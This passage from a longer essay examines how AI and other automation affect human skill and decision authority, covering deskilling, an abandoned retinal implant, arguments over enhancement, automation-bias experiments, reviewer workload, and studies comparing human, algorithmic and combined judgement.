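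There is less evidence from ordinary work. In the survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they read less documentation, used debugging tools less and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported practically no change in how often they fixed bugs or solved hard problems independently. People's impressions of their own work can be wrong, as the Turkish students' were. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled studies can measure learning but are small, while records of AI use cover millions of tasks but don't show what anyone can do without it.

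### Help that builds a skill

Some studies found no harm, or a benefit. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI mentoring for disadvantaged students that was not allowed to give answers and focused on strategy and reflection. The mentoring seemed to help the students manage their own learning.

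*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) suggests that AI tools don't always have to withhold answers to preserve learning. Novice programmers who could have an AI write code for them learned no less than those who couldn't, and the ones who already knew more did better on a later test if they had used the AI. Perhaps they had enough background to learn from the code it wrote. The study also had learners modify code by hand, so they still got some practice.

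People who get help may keep a skill if they still do the part of the work that teaches it. This is easier to arrange in a classroom than in an office. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

Some lost skills are not worth saving. Few people regret that they can't navigate by the stars or extract a square root by hand. A loss matters more when the machine sometimes fails, or when the person's job is to catch its mistakes. Both are true for pilots, and Bastani and colleagues mention that the US aviation regulator recommended that pilots rely less on autopilot for this reason. Practising without the machine sacrifices some efficiency every time, but that is a fairly small sacrifice for the protection it gives if a failure could kill people.

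### When the maker stops supporting the device

Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, a retinal implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the eye's light-sensing cells. A camera in a pair of glasses sent video to a small processor worn on the body, which turned it into signals for 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw flashes and patches of light, and some learned to use them to find a doorway or follow a crossing. The Argus II is an especially clear case of augmentation because users still decided where to walk.

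Second Sight stopped making the implant in 2019 to concentrate on a device for the brain, and it laid off most of its staff in 2020 when it nearly ran out of money. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in "Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported" (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2022) that the more than 350 people with the company's implants could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. One user, Jeroen Perk, broke his processor in 2020 and had to look for another himself. An implant that has stopped working stays in the eye unless it is surgically removed, and it can complicate medical scans.

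These patients hadn't handed over any decision about their lives, yet a company's managers could in effect decide whether they would go on seeing. A hearing aid user can usually switch to another brand, and Otto, in Clark and Chalmers's example, could buy another notebook. Argus users couldn't switch because no other company made parts that worked with the electrodes in their eyes.

People depend more on a machine's maker when they have lost the skill the machine supplies. If the price of an AI subscription doubles, a programmer who has forgotten how to debug her own code will probably pay it rather than cancel.

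Regulators could require implant makers to set aside money for repairs, keep a stock of parts, or hand over technical plans if they close. This would raise costs, and small companies might then avoid rare diseases. Some Argus users might have preferred a few years of partial sight to none. But patients can only make that choice if somebody tells them before surgery that support may end.

### The case for enhancement

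The costs so far have been practical, and better tools and contracts might reduce them. Some philosophers think there is a deeper problem with enhancement, which they define as raising human abilities beyond their ordinary range. Treatment, by contrast, restores normal health. The Argus II was a treatment, while an implant that let its wearer see infrared light would be an enhancement.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord set out a well-known argument for enhancement in "The Reversal Test" (2006). Suppose someone objects to a safe way of making everybody more intelligent. If she wouldn't want everybody to be less intelligent either, she seems to believe that the present level is about the best possible. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly there, and unless she can explain why it did, she probably just prefers what she is used to.

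She might answer that society has adapted to the present level and any change would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a second story. A chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors give people a permanent treatment that exactly cancels the effect. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its old level if nobody does anything. Few people would want to put the chemical back. If so, it is hard to see why reaching the same level deliberately would be wrong. This challenges objections to enhancement as such, but it doesn't prove that any particular enhancement is a good idea, because the story leaves out side effects.

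Julian Savulescu goes further and argues that enhancement can be a duty. In "Genetic Interventions and the Ethics of Enhancement of Human Beings" (2007), he imagines a gifted child who needs a simple food supplement to stay gifted, and whose parents neglect to give it. The same supplement would make another, ordinary child gifted, but that child's parents also neglect to give it. Both children end up with ordinary abilities. Savulescu thinks that if the first parents did wrong, so did the second. He holds that disease matters because it makes lives go worse, and that the same reason supports improving a healthy life. A critic could reply that taking away an ability is worse than failing to add one, but many people would find that hard to accept when the supplement is cheap.

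Allen Buchanan argues from history in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) that people have been enhancing themselves for thousands of years. Reading, writing and arithmetic all greatly extended what a human mind could do, and he sees no reason to treat a biomedical enhancement as suspect just because it works on the body directly. He also stresses that many enhancements benefit other people as well as the person who has them. For example, one person's ability to write makes other people's ability to read more valuable.

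### Fairness and the pressure to keep up

The most common objection is that rich people would get enhancements first and pull further ahead. Buchanan takes this seriously, but it is mainly a reason to spread enhancements quickly, much as unequal access to schooling was a reason to build more schools.

Pressure to keep up is harder to deal with, because equal access can make it worse. Suppose two equally good candidates want a job that is worth 10 to each of them, and each can take a drug that improves interview performance but has side effects that are as bad for them as losing 2. If neither takes it, each has an even chance of the job, which is worth 5. If only one takes it, she gets the job and ends up with 8, while the other gets nothing. If both take it, their chances are even again, but the side effects leave each with 3 instead of 5. Each does better by taking the drug whatever the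 other does, so both take it and end up worse off than if the drug didn't exist.

Buchanan's point about shared benefits can change that result. If the drug also made life better by 4 for anyone who took it, whether or not she got the job, both candidates would end up with 7 instead of 5. So the objection is strongest against enhancements that mainly help people beat each other, and weak against those useful in themselves.

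This bears on whether it is enough that the augmented person still decides. Both candidates freely chose the drug in the ordinary sense, and neither would delegate any decisions by taking it, but they had little real choice about being enhanced. Similarly, a junior programmer might want to learn a library properly but feel pressure to use AI because her colleagues all finish sooner with it. She could make every decision about her code and still have little real choice about working that way.

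### Sandel and the value of limits

Michael Sandel argues in *The Case against Perfection* (2007) that enhancement would still be troubling if everyone had equal access and chose it freely. His main objection is to the drive to master human nature, which he thinks leaves no room for appreciating life as a gift. Parents who design a child's talents, for example, may find it harder to accept the child they get. Sandel doesn't object to medicine, because restoring health lets natural abilities flourish instead of trying to override them.

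He also has an argument about solidarity that doesn't depend on gratitude. People share risks through insurance and taxes partly because nobody chose their own talents or genes. If people could choose them, the successful might think they owed nothing to anyone, and those who struggled might get the blame for not having enhanced themselves. This seems to me to be the most persuasive part of Sandel's case, although

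 it is a prediction about how people would behave, and a country could keep its public health insurance however its citizens came by their talents.

In "Is There a Problem with Enhancement?" (2005), Frances Kamm raised a sharper objection to Sandel's argument about mastery. Even if wanting to master everything is a bad trait, an act that comes from it can still be good. A vain surgeon who operates only to be admired still saves the patient. Sandel's main examples are also of parents choosing for their children, so they apply less clearly to an adult who wants a better memory for herself.

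### The encyclical and the reply to it

Pope Leo XIV made a religious case for limits in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Paragraphs 112 to 126 concern transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Leo accepts technology that relieves suffering, but he rejects treating the human being as something to be surpassed.

According to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo insists that neither he nor the Church opposes technological progress. He calls for AI to be "disarmed", by which he means keeping it from dominating humanity and freeing it from monopolistic control. People with unsupported eye implants might well agree with him about monopolies, even if they disagree with him about transhumanism.

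Supporters of enhancement can reply that relieving suffering and surpassing human limits are often the same project. Hardly anyone objects to treating arthritis, heart disease or dementia. But if doctors could cure every disease of old age, people would probably live longer than anyone ever has, and no single cure would seem to go too far. Savulescu would add that suffering matters because it makes lives go worse, so it would be odd to stop improving lives once they are merely normal.

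Leo's distinction can still hold despite this reply if it is more about people's aims, and their view of those they leave behind, than about which devices they use. Someone can want a better memory without regarding people with ordinary memories as obsolete. Read this way, the distinction is little help to a regulator deciding whether to approve a particular implant, but it does identify an attitude worth worrying about.

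Bostrom worries about that attitude too. In "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), he argues that enhanced and unenhanced people could both have full dignity, and that respecting one doesn't require looking down on the other. He and Leo agree that contempt for unenhanced people would be wrong. Much of their disagreement is about whether wanting to exceed human limits tends to produce that contempt. Literacy is perhaps the closest thing to a test of this. Almost nobody wants to reverse it, but adults who can't read now struggle to find work or fill in a form, and many hide the fact out of shame.

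## Does a person with the last word really decide?

A programmer who can no longer debug code may still have the job of approving it. She keeps formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but real authority can pass to the machine without anybody transferring it. She may accept its output over her own evidence, a tendency called automation bias. She may also lack the time to check, know only what the machine shows her about the case, be out of practice, or face consequences whenever she disagrees.

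### The jobs that automation leaves to people

Writing mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation tends to leave people with the tasks it has made them least fit to do. Designers automate what they know how to, and the operator does the rest, mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This ability fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching a screen may be a novice again when the alarm sounds. Something is probably wrong with the plant at that point, so the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also has little idea of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come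 in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

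She also saw a problem that better concentration wouldn't fix. If a company installs a computer because it decides better than a person, it is unclear how a person could tell which of its decisions to reject. She called this "an impossible task". That seems too strong for some kinds of review, since a reviewer can make worse decisions than the machine overall and still have information it lacks. The doctor with one intensive-care bed could rightly reject a sound ranking if Bruno had told her an hour earlier that he didn't want a ventilator. But a reviewer who sees only the machine's summary of a case has no such advantage.

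Bainbridge suspected that the operators of her day relied on skills they had learned before automation, and that the next generation wouldn't have them. The Polish endoscopists also had long experience without AI, but their successors may train with it from the start.

### Following wrong advice

People can also go along with a machine even when they are able to check it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

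*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on decisions made with a chatbot. In three experiments, the two Wharton School researchers gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

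In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They were more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

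Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish this from using a tool strategically, such as doing a sum on a calculator while solving a larger problem. But their experiments can't fully separate surrender from honest mistakes. They counted everyone who followed a wrong answer as surrendering, including people who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Some of those people would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot gave wrong answers that people already find tempting. The drop of about 14 percentage points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 79.8%.

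The participants were solving puzzles for a study, and professionals might be more careful about work they know. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 50. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. Experience clearly helped, but even the experts did much worse with a bad suggestion. (A wrong grade doesn't always change what happens to the patient.)

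Newer work suggests that teaching people about AI isn't enough either. In a preprint, "Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians" (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors whose chatbot advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% on diagnosis, while those who got advice without the errors scored 84.9%.

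### Seventy-two seconds

Many reviewers have far less time than those doctors. Suppose an official has to review 400 automated decisions about benefits in eight hours. She has 72 seconds for each case if she never takes a break. If it takes five minutes to read a file properly, she can read 96 files and must approve the other 304 unread. Suppose also that the software is wrong in 5% of cases, or 20 a day. If she picks the 96 files at random, she will read only about five of the 20 wrong decisions.

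Disagreeing takes time too. If she must spend ten minutes writing a justification for each override, one override takes up the time for more than eight other cases. Overriding all 20 errors would take 200 minutes and leave her an average of 42 seconds to read each file. The more mistakes she corrects, the less chance she has of finding the next one. Her manager may notice only that she is slower than her colleagues.

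She could spend 30 seconds on each of 300 routine cases, which would leave more than three minutes for each of the other 100. That is a sensible plan if she can tell which cases are routine. But if the software sorts them by its own confidence, its high-confidence errors will be among the cases she reviews for only 30 seconds.

Something similar seems to have happened in Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Job-centre staff could change the category, but Jędrzej Niklas wrote in a 2019 article for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, that staff questioned fewer than one in a hundred of the software's decisions. The reasons he gave included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective.

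Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in their second experiment, giving some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. These people weren't noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice (72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit), but they were worse at replacing it with the right answer. When they consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer, they gave the right one only 6.2% of the time, compared with 19.7% across all three experiments. Some of the gap may come from people who ran out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. Even so, a reviewer in a hurry may suspect a mistake and be unable to correct it.

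### APACHE

A machine's advice can also gain authority gradually, even among experts. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn described how this might happen in "Human Agency and Responsible Computing" (1992; reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics*, 2007). Their example was APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a system for predicting outcomes for intensive care patients. A former employee of the company behind APACHE recalls in InformationWeek's *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?* that in the 1990s its software predicted patients' mortality, length of stay and resource needs.

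Friedman and Kahn discussed using APACHE to determine when to withdraw life support, which clinics had not yet begun to do. They first imagined a version that would itself switch off life support, which would plainly be delegation. But at least some of APACHE's developers wanted doctors only to consult it. These developers wrote that its predictions "should never dictate clinical decisions", because doctors often have to consider much more than physiological data.

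Friedman and Kahn doubted that this restriction would hold. If APACHE kept performing well, staff would come to trust it, and the profession would give its recommendations more and more weight. Acting on them might become routine. Even an experienced doctor might then find it hard to disagree, because she would be challenging her colleagues as well as a computer. At that point the computer's prediction would in effect determine the decision, although the software was the same and doctors still had the right to refuse.

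This was a prediction, not a report of what happened in any hospital. It is plausible partly because the two possible mistakes would have different consequences for the doctor. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she has done what everyone else does, but if she rejects the recommendation and the patient dies after weeks of painful treatment, she has to explain herself. The records could also become misleading. Patients who lose life support because APACHE predicted their death will usually die, which makes the prediction look accurate, so a doctor would have trouble finding independent evidence that the system was wrong.

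Sometimes people have such evidence and don't act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts how, in 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the airliner as civilian. Their captains didn't dispute the Vincennes' identification, because they thought its sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information that they themselves lacked.

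### How to test a reviewer

An organisation might try to find out whether its reviewers still decide by counting how often they override the machine. The number means little by itself. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she overrides by mistake. Her override rate is

*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

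Suppose she overrides eight of her 400 daily cases, or 2%, and never overrides a correct decision. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, she catches every error. If it is wrong 10% of the time, it makes 40 errors and she misses 32, although her override rate is the same.

A higher override rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. When people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment consulted the chatbot, they overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its correct ones. If a reviewer overrode at the same rates with a machine that was wrong 5% of the time, she would override about 8% of its outputs, and nearly nine in ten of those overrides would reject a correct output.

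To separate these possibilities, the organisation can insert test cases to which it already knows the answer. Some should have a wrong recommendation and some a correct one, and the reviewer shouldn't know which cases are tests. The shares of wrong and correct recommendations she overrides estimate *c* and *f* respectively. The organisation must remove the test cases before they affect anyone. It also needs enough test cases, because a reviewer who catches eight of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. Two planted errors a day would give 50 in five working weeks, while making up only 0.5% of her cases.

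Airports already do something like this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. But planted errors can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (2005) that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, the reviewer will probably catch a larger share of errors during the test than she normally does. Planting errors permanently might therefore make her more alert.

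Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting it. Distrust can be dangerous too. An operator of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Planting only a few errors, and telling the reviewer afterwards which ones they were, should limit distrust. A harder problem is that an organisation can only plant the kinds of error it has thought of, so a good score doesn't show that the reviewer would notice a new kind.

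### Can organisations give people back real authority?

Ben Green thinks that governments have relied far too much on human review. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee official algorithms. He concluded from the evidence that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make things worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency can defend a dubious algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and the official may then take the blame. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Both would go through public review before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

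One reply is that an organisation can change the causes of weak oversight. The most encouraging evidence comes from "A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (2020), in which Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where software gave each report a risk score. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The call workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation in those cases, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Information the software didn't use, including what the caller had told them, gave them some basis for disagreeing.

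Interface design can help too. In "To Trust or to Think" (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI, for example by having them decide for themselves before seeing its suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction may well choose a less effective design.

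In the third Wharton experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These people overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others.

| | No AI | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

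People who got the bonus and feedback did better in every condition. But wrong advice still left them about 19 points below their score without AI, compared with 12 points for people who got neither. They seem to have tried harder at everything without becoming less vulnerable to the machine's mistakes. Immediate feedback is also rare in real work. A radiologist may wait years to learn that she missed a cancer, and a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

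The remedy for lost practice is old and fairly uncontroversial. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand briefly every shift, or at least train on a simulator. She knew of one plant where the night shift switched the process to manual whenever no manager was there. Airlines teach pilots how their automation works and can fail, and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally, according to The Straits Times. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

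The reply to Green therefore holds for some jobs, such as the hotline, where people have their own information and a realistic chance to use it. It doesn't justify policies that only require a person to approve each decision. Green seems right to demand evidence, and planting errors is one way to get it.

The official also needs time to examine the evidence. At five minutes each, her 400 daily cases would take more than 33 hours, which would require at least four full-time reviewers working without breaks. An agency that bought the software to save money may not want to hire them. It could instead stop claiming that she decides every case and have her properly read 96 randomly chosen files a day. She would still miss most individual errors, but the agency would soon know roughly how often its software was wrong.

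## Do people, machines or both together decide best?

The official with 400 files a day will miss most of her software's errors. If she makes more errors than the software does, this may do little harm, and the correct decisions she overturns could be the bigger problem.

This leads to a serious argument against keeping people in charge. Suppose doctors misjudge 10% of cases and a machine misjudges 6%. For every 1,000 patients, leaving the decision to the doctors means 40 extra mistakes, and some patients may die of them. In a criminal court, some of the 40 would be people jailed for no good reason. Anyone who still wants a person to decide has to justify those mistakes to the people harmed by them. The argument is much older than modern AI. A recent example is *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?* (Kahn, 2025), which reported that AI was outperforming some professionals and argued that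 the humans are often the problem.

### Clinicians and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. A clinician thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, while a statistical rule combines them by a fixed formula. About 20 studies had tried both, and the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

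The earliest was a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. His crude formula gave each man one point for each of 21 facts, such as the type of offence, that was in his favour. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the formula at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

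Grove later collected 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failures. The formula was clearly more accurate than the clinicians in 64, about as accurate in another 64, and less accurate in eight. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula used. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they gave no reason to trust clinicians over formulas in any particular field.

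Human inconsistency is part of the explanation. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the ratings of each of 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to tell psychosis from neurosis. Every formula was more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it applied the clinician's views the same way each time.

Many clinicians objected that statistics describe groups, while every patient is unique. Grove and Meehl replied with a story about a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette. He can choose a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet or one loaded with five. He is unique too, and he will play only once, but he would be foolish not to care which revolver he picks.

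A better objection is that a clinician may know something the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. If he has just broken his leg, everyone would overrule the formula. But Grove and Meehl pointed out that clinicians can't usually be right when they overrule it. When the clinician and the formula agree on a yes-or-no prediction, they are equally accurate. If clinicians were right in most of the cases where they disagreed, they would beat the formula overall, and the studies show that they don't.

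Clinicians may still sometimes be right to overrule the formula. Many of their disagreements with it come from their own inconsistency, and these could hide a smaller number of real broken-leg cases, in which the clinician knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl allowed for this and suggested that clinicians should overrule only on very strong grounds, although they knew of no study that had tested the idea. Staff at the child-welfare hotline seem to have recognised some broken-leg cases.

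Grove and Meehl concluded that using the less accurate method for decisions like parole was "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical."

Recht accepts the evidence but thinks the contest was set up to favour the formula. It covered questions with a few possible answers, used data that a machine could read, and scored everyone by their average success. Under those rules, the best strategy is to treat people with the same data alike and predict whatever has worked best for such people before, which is what a good formula does. This explains Meehl's result more than it refutes it, since a better average on parole decisions means fewer victims or fewer needless prisoners. But it does limit where the result applies. Meehl himself thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what might be troubling a patient.

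Recht also warns that formulas go out of date as populations change. Grove and Meehl had already replied to this objection that a clinician's experience goes out of date too. That is fair, but someone has to keep checking a formula's accuracy, and Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades.

### The defendants whose outcomes nobody saw

Bail decisions bring out the cost in liberty. American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, and the decision hinges on what he would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated how much better an algorithm could do. In their simulation, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any more crime. ("Crime" in these figures mainly means failing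 to appear in court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider.)

Comparing judges with algorithms is difficult because nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have appeared in court. Suppose 100 defendants look identical in their case files. A judge releases 70 of them, and 14 of those, or 20%, fail to appear. She jails the other 30 because of something she noticed in court, and 18 of them would have failed to appear. The true risk for the whole group is 32%, but an algorithm that learns only from the released defendants will estimate it at 20%. It might then release the people the judge was right to worry about, and it would appear to perform better than it did.

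Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The researchers know what happened to all 90, so they can let the algorithm choose ten of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If the algorithm's 80 behave better, it has chosen better than the strict judge did. This comparison requires no guesses about defendants in jail, but the headline figures are less secure because a simulation of the whole system needs estimates for defendants whom judges jailed.

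Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violence or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could also reduce racial disparities, so a judge with these aims would still have reason to want its help. But a court that bought the algorithm would probably leave the final decision to the judge, and the study didn't test how well judges would decide with the algorithm's help.

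### Do people and machines do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of this question, covering 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Each effect size is a difference in performance, measured relative to how much results usually vary (Hedges' *g*). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

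Both results can be true because one compares the combination with people alone, and the other compares it with whichever of the two does better alone. A company whose staff start using an AI tool may see an improvement and never find out that the tool would have done better by itself. The second comparison is demanding because it assumes that someone knows in advance whether the people or the machine are better at the task. An organisation that doesn't know might reasonably choose the combination as insurance.

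When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in diagnosing a patient or spotting a deepfake, the combination did worse by 0.27. When they created something, such as text or images, it did better by 0.19. That gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI the routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

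The result depended even more on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same kind of AI assistance for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Malone told MIT Sloan that this is because people who are good at a task also tend to be better at knowing when to trust the AI.

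The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, so they provide little direct evidence about current models. But if combinations of people and machines do worst when the machine outperforms the person, better machines could make the problem more common.

### What a reviewer adds and takes away

A careful reviewer can make a good machine's decisions less accurate. In 1,000 cases, the machine that errs 6% of the time gets 60 wrong and 940 right. Suppose the reviewer corrects 30% of the errors, which is 18, but wrongly overrules 5% of the correct decisions, which is 47. That leaves 42 of the machine's errors and adds 47 of the reviewer's, so the final error rate is 8.9%. This is better than the 10% that people manage alone but worse than the machine's 6%, which is the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found on average.

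With *e* again for the machine's error rate, and *c* and *f* for the shares of its errors and of its correct decisions that the reviewer overrules, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

This is lower than *e* only if

*c* > *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*.

If the machine gets 6% of decisions wrong (*e* = 0.06) and the reviewer wrongly overrules 5% of its correct ones (*f* = 0.05), she has to catch more than 78% of its errors to improve on its accuracy. Correct decisions are so much more common than errors that wrongly overruling even a small share of them adds many errors. The reviewer overruled 65 decisions and was right about 18 of them, when she needed to be right about more than half. Grove and Meehl make the same point using the example of a broken leg, an unusual fact that justifies overruling a formula's prediction.

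It would probably be easier for her to overrule the machine less often. If she still caught 30% of its errors, she would improve on it as long as she wrongly overruled fewer than 18 of its 940 correct decisions, or about 1.9%. If she can't avoid wrongly overruling at least 5% of correct decisions, she makes things worse whenever the machine errs in fewer than about 4.8% of cases, even if she catches every mistake.

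Perhaps reviewers could learn when to overrule the machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants in any condition whether their answers were right. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases with no practice, which gave participants little chance to learn when the machine goes wrong. With feedback, the combination beat the better party by 0.12, and without it the combination lost by 0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also gave explanations, which were associated with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it.

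This is tentative, as Berger and colleagues say, because none of the experiments compared the same task with and without feedback. Older evidence is less encouraging. Grove and Meehl describe a study in which judges got immediate feedback on 861 cases and still did much worse than a simple four-variable formula. In the Wharton experiments, bonuses and feedback did not protect people from wrong advice either.

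### Combining judgements without a reviewer

People and machines can also judge each case separately, with a formula combining their judgements. This often works well because they tend to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic case descriptions, in which groups of several people and several AI models did best. People's judgements may help even when they are less accurate than the machine's. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) examined predictions of the results of neuroscience studies, a task language models do better than people. Adding people's predictions still improved the result when the formula gave more weight to whoever was more confident.

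However, each doctor in such a group only supplies evidence, and the formula determines the diagnosis. Decisions may therefore be more accurate when people contribute to all of them without having the final say.

### A trial with 106,000 women

Case descriptions and puzzles leave out most of what happens in a hospital. The best evidence from real care is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI first scored the images for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

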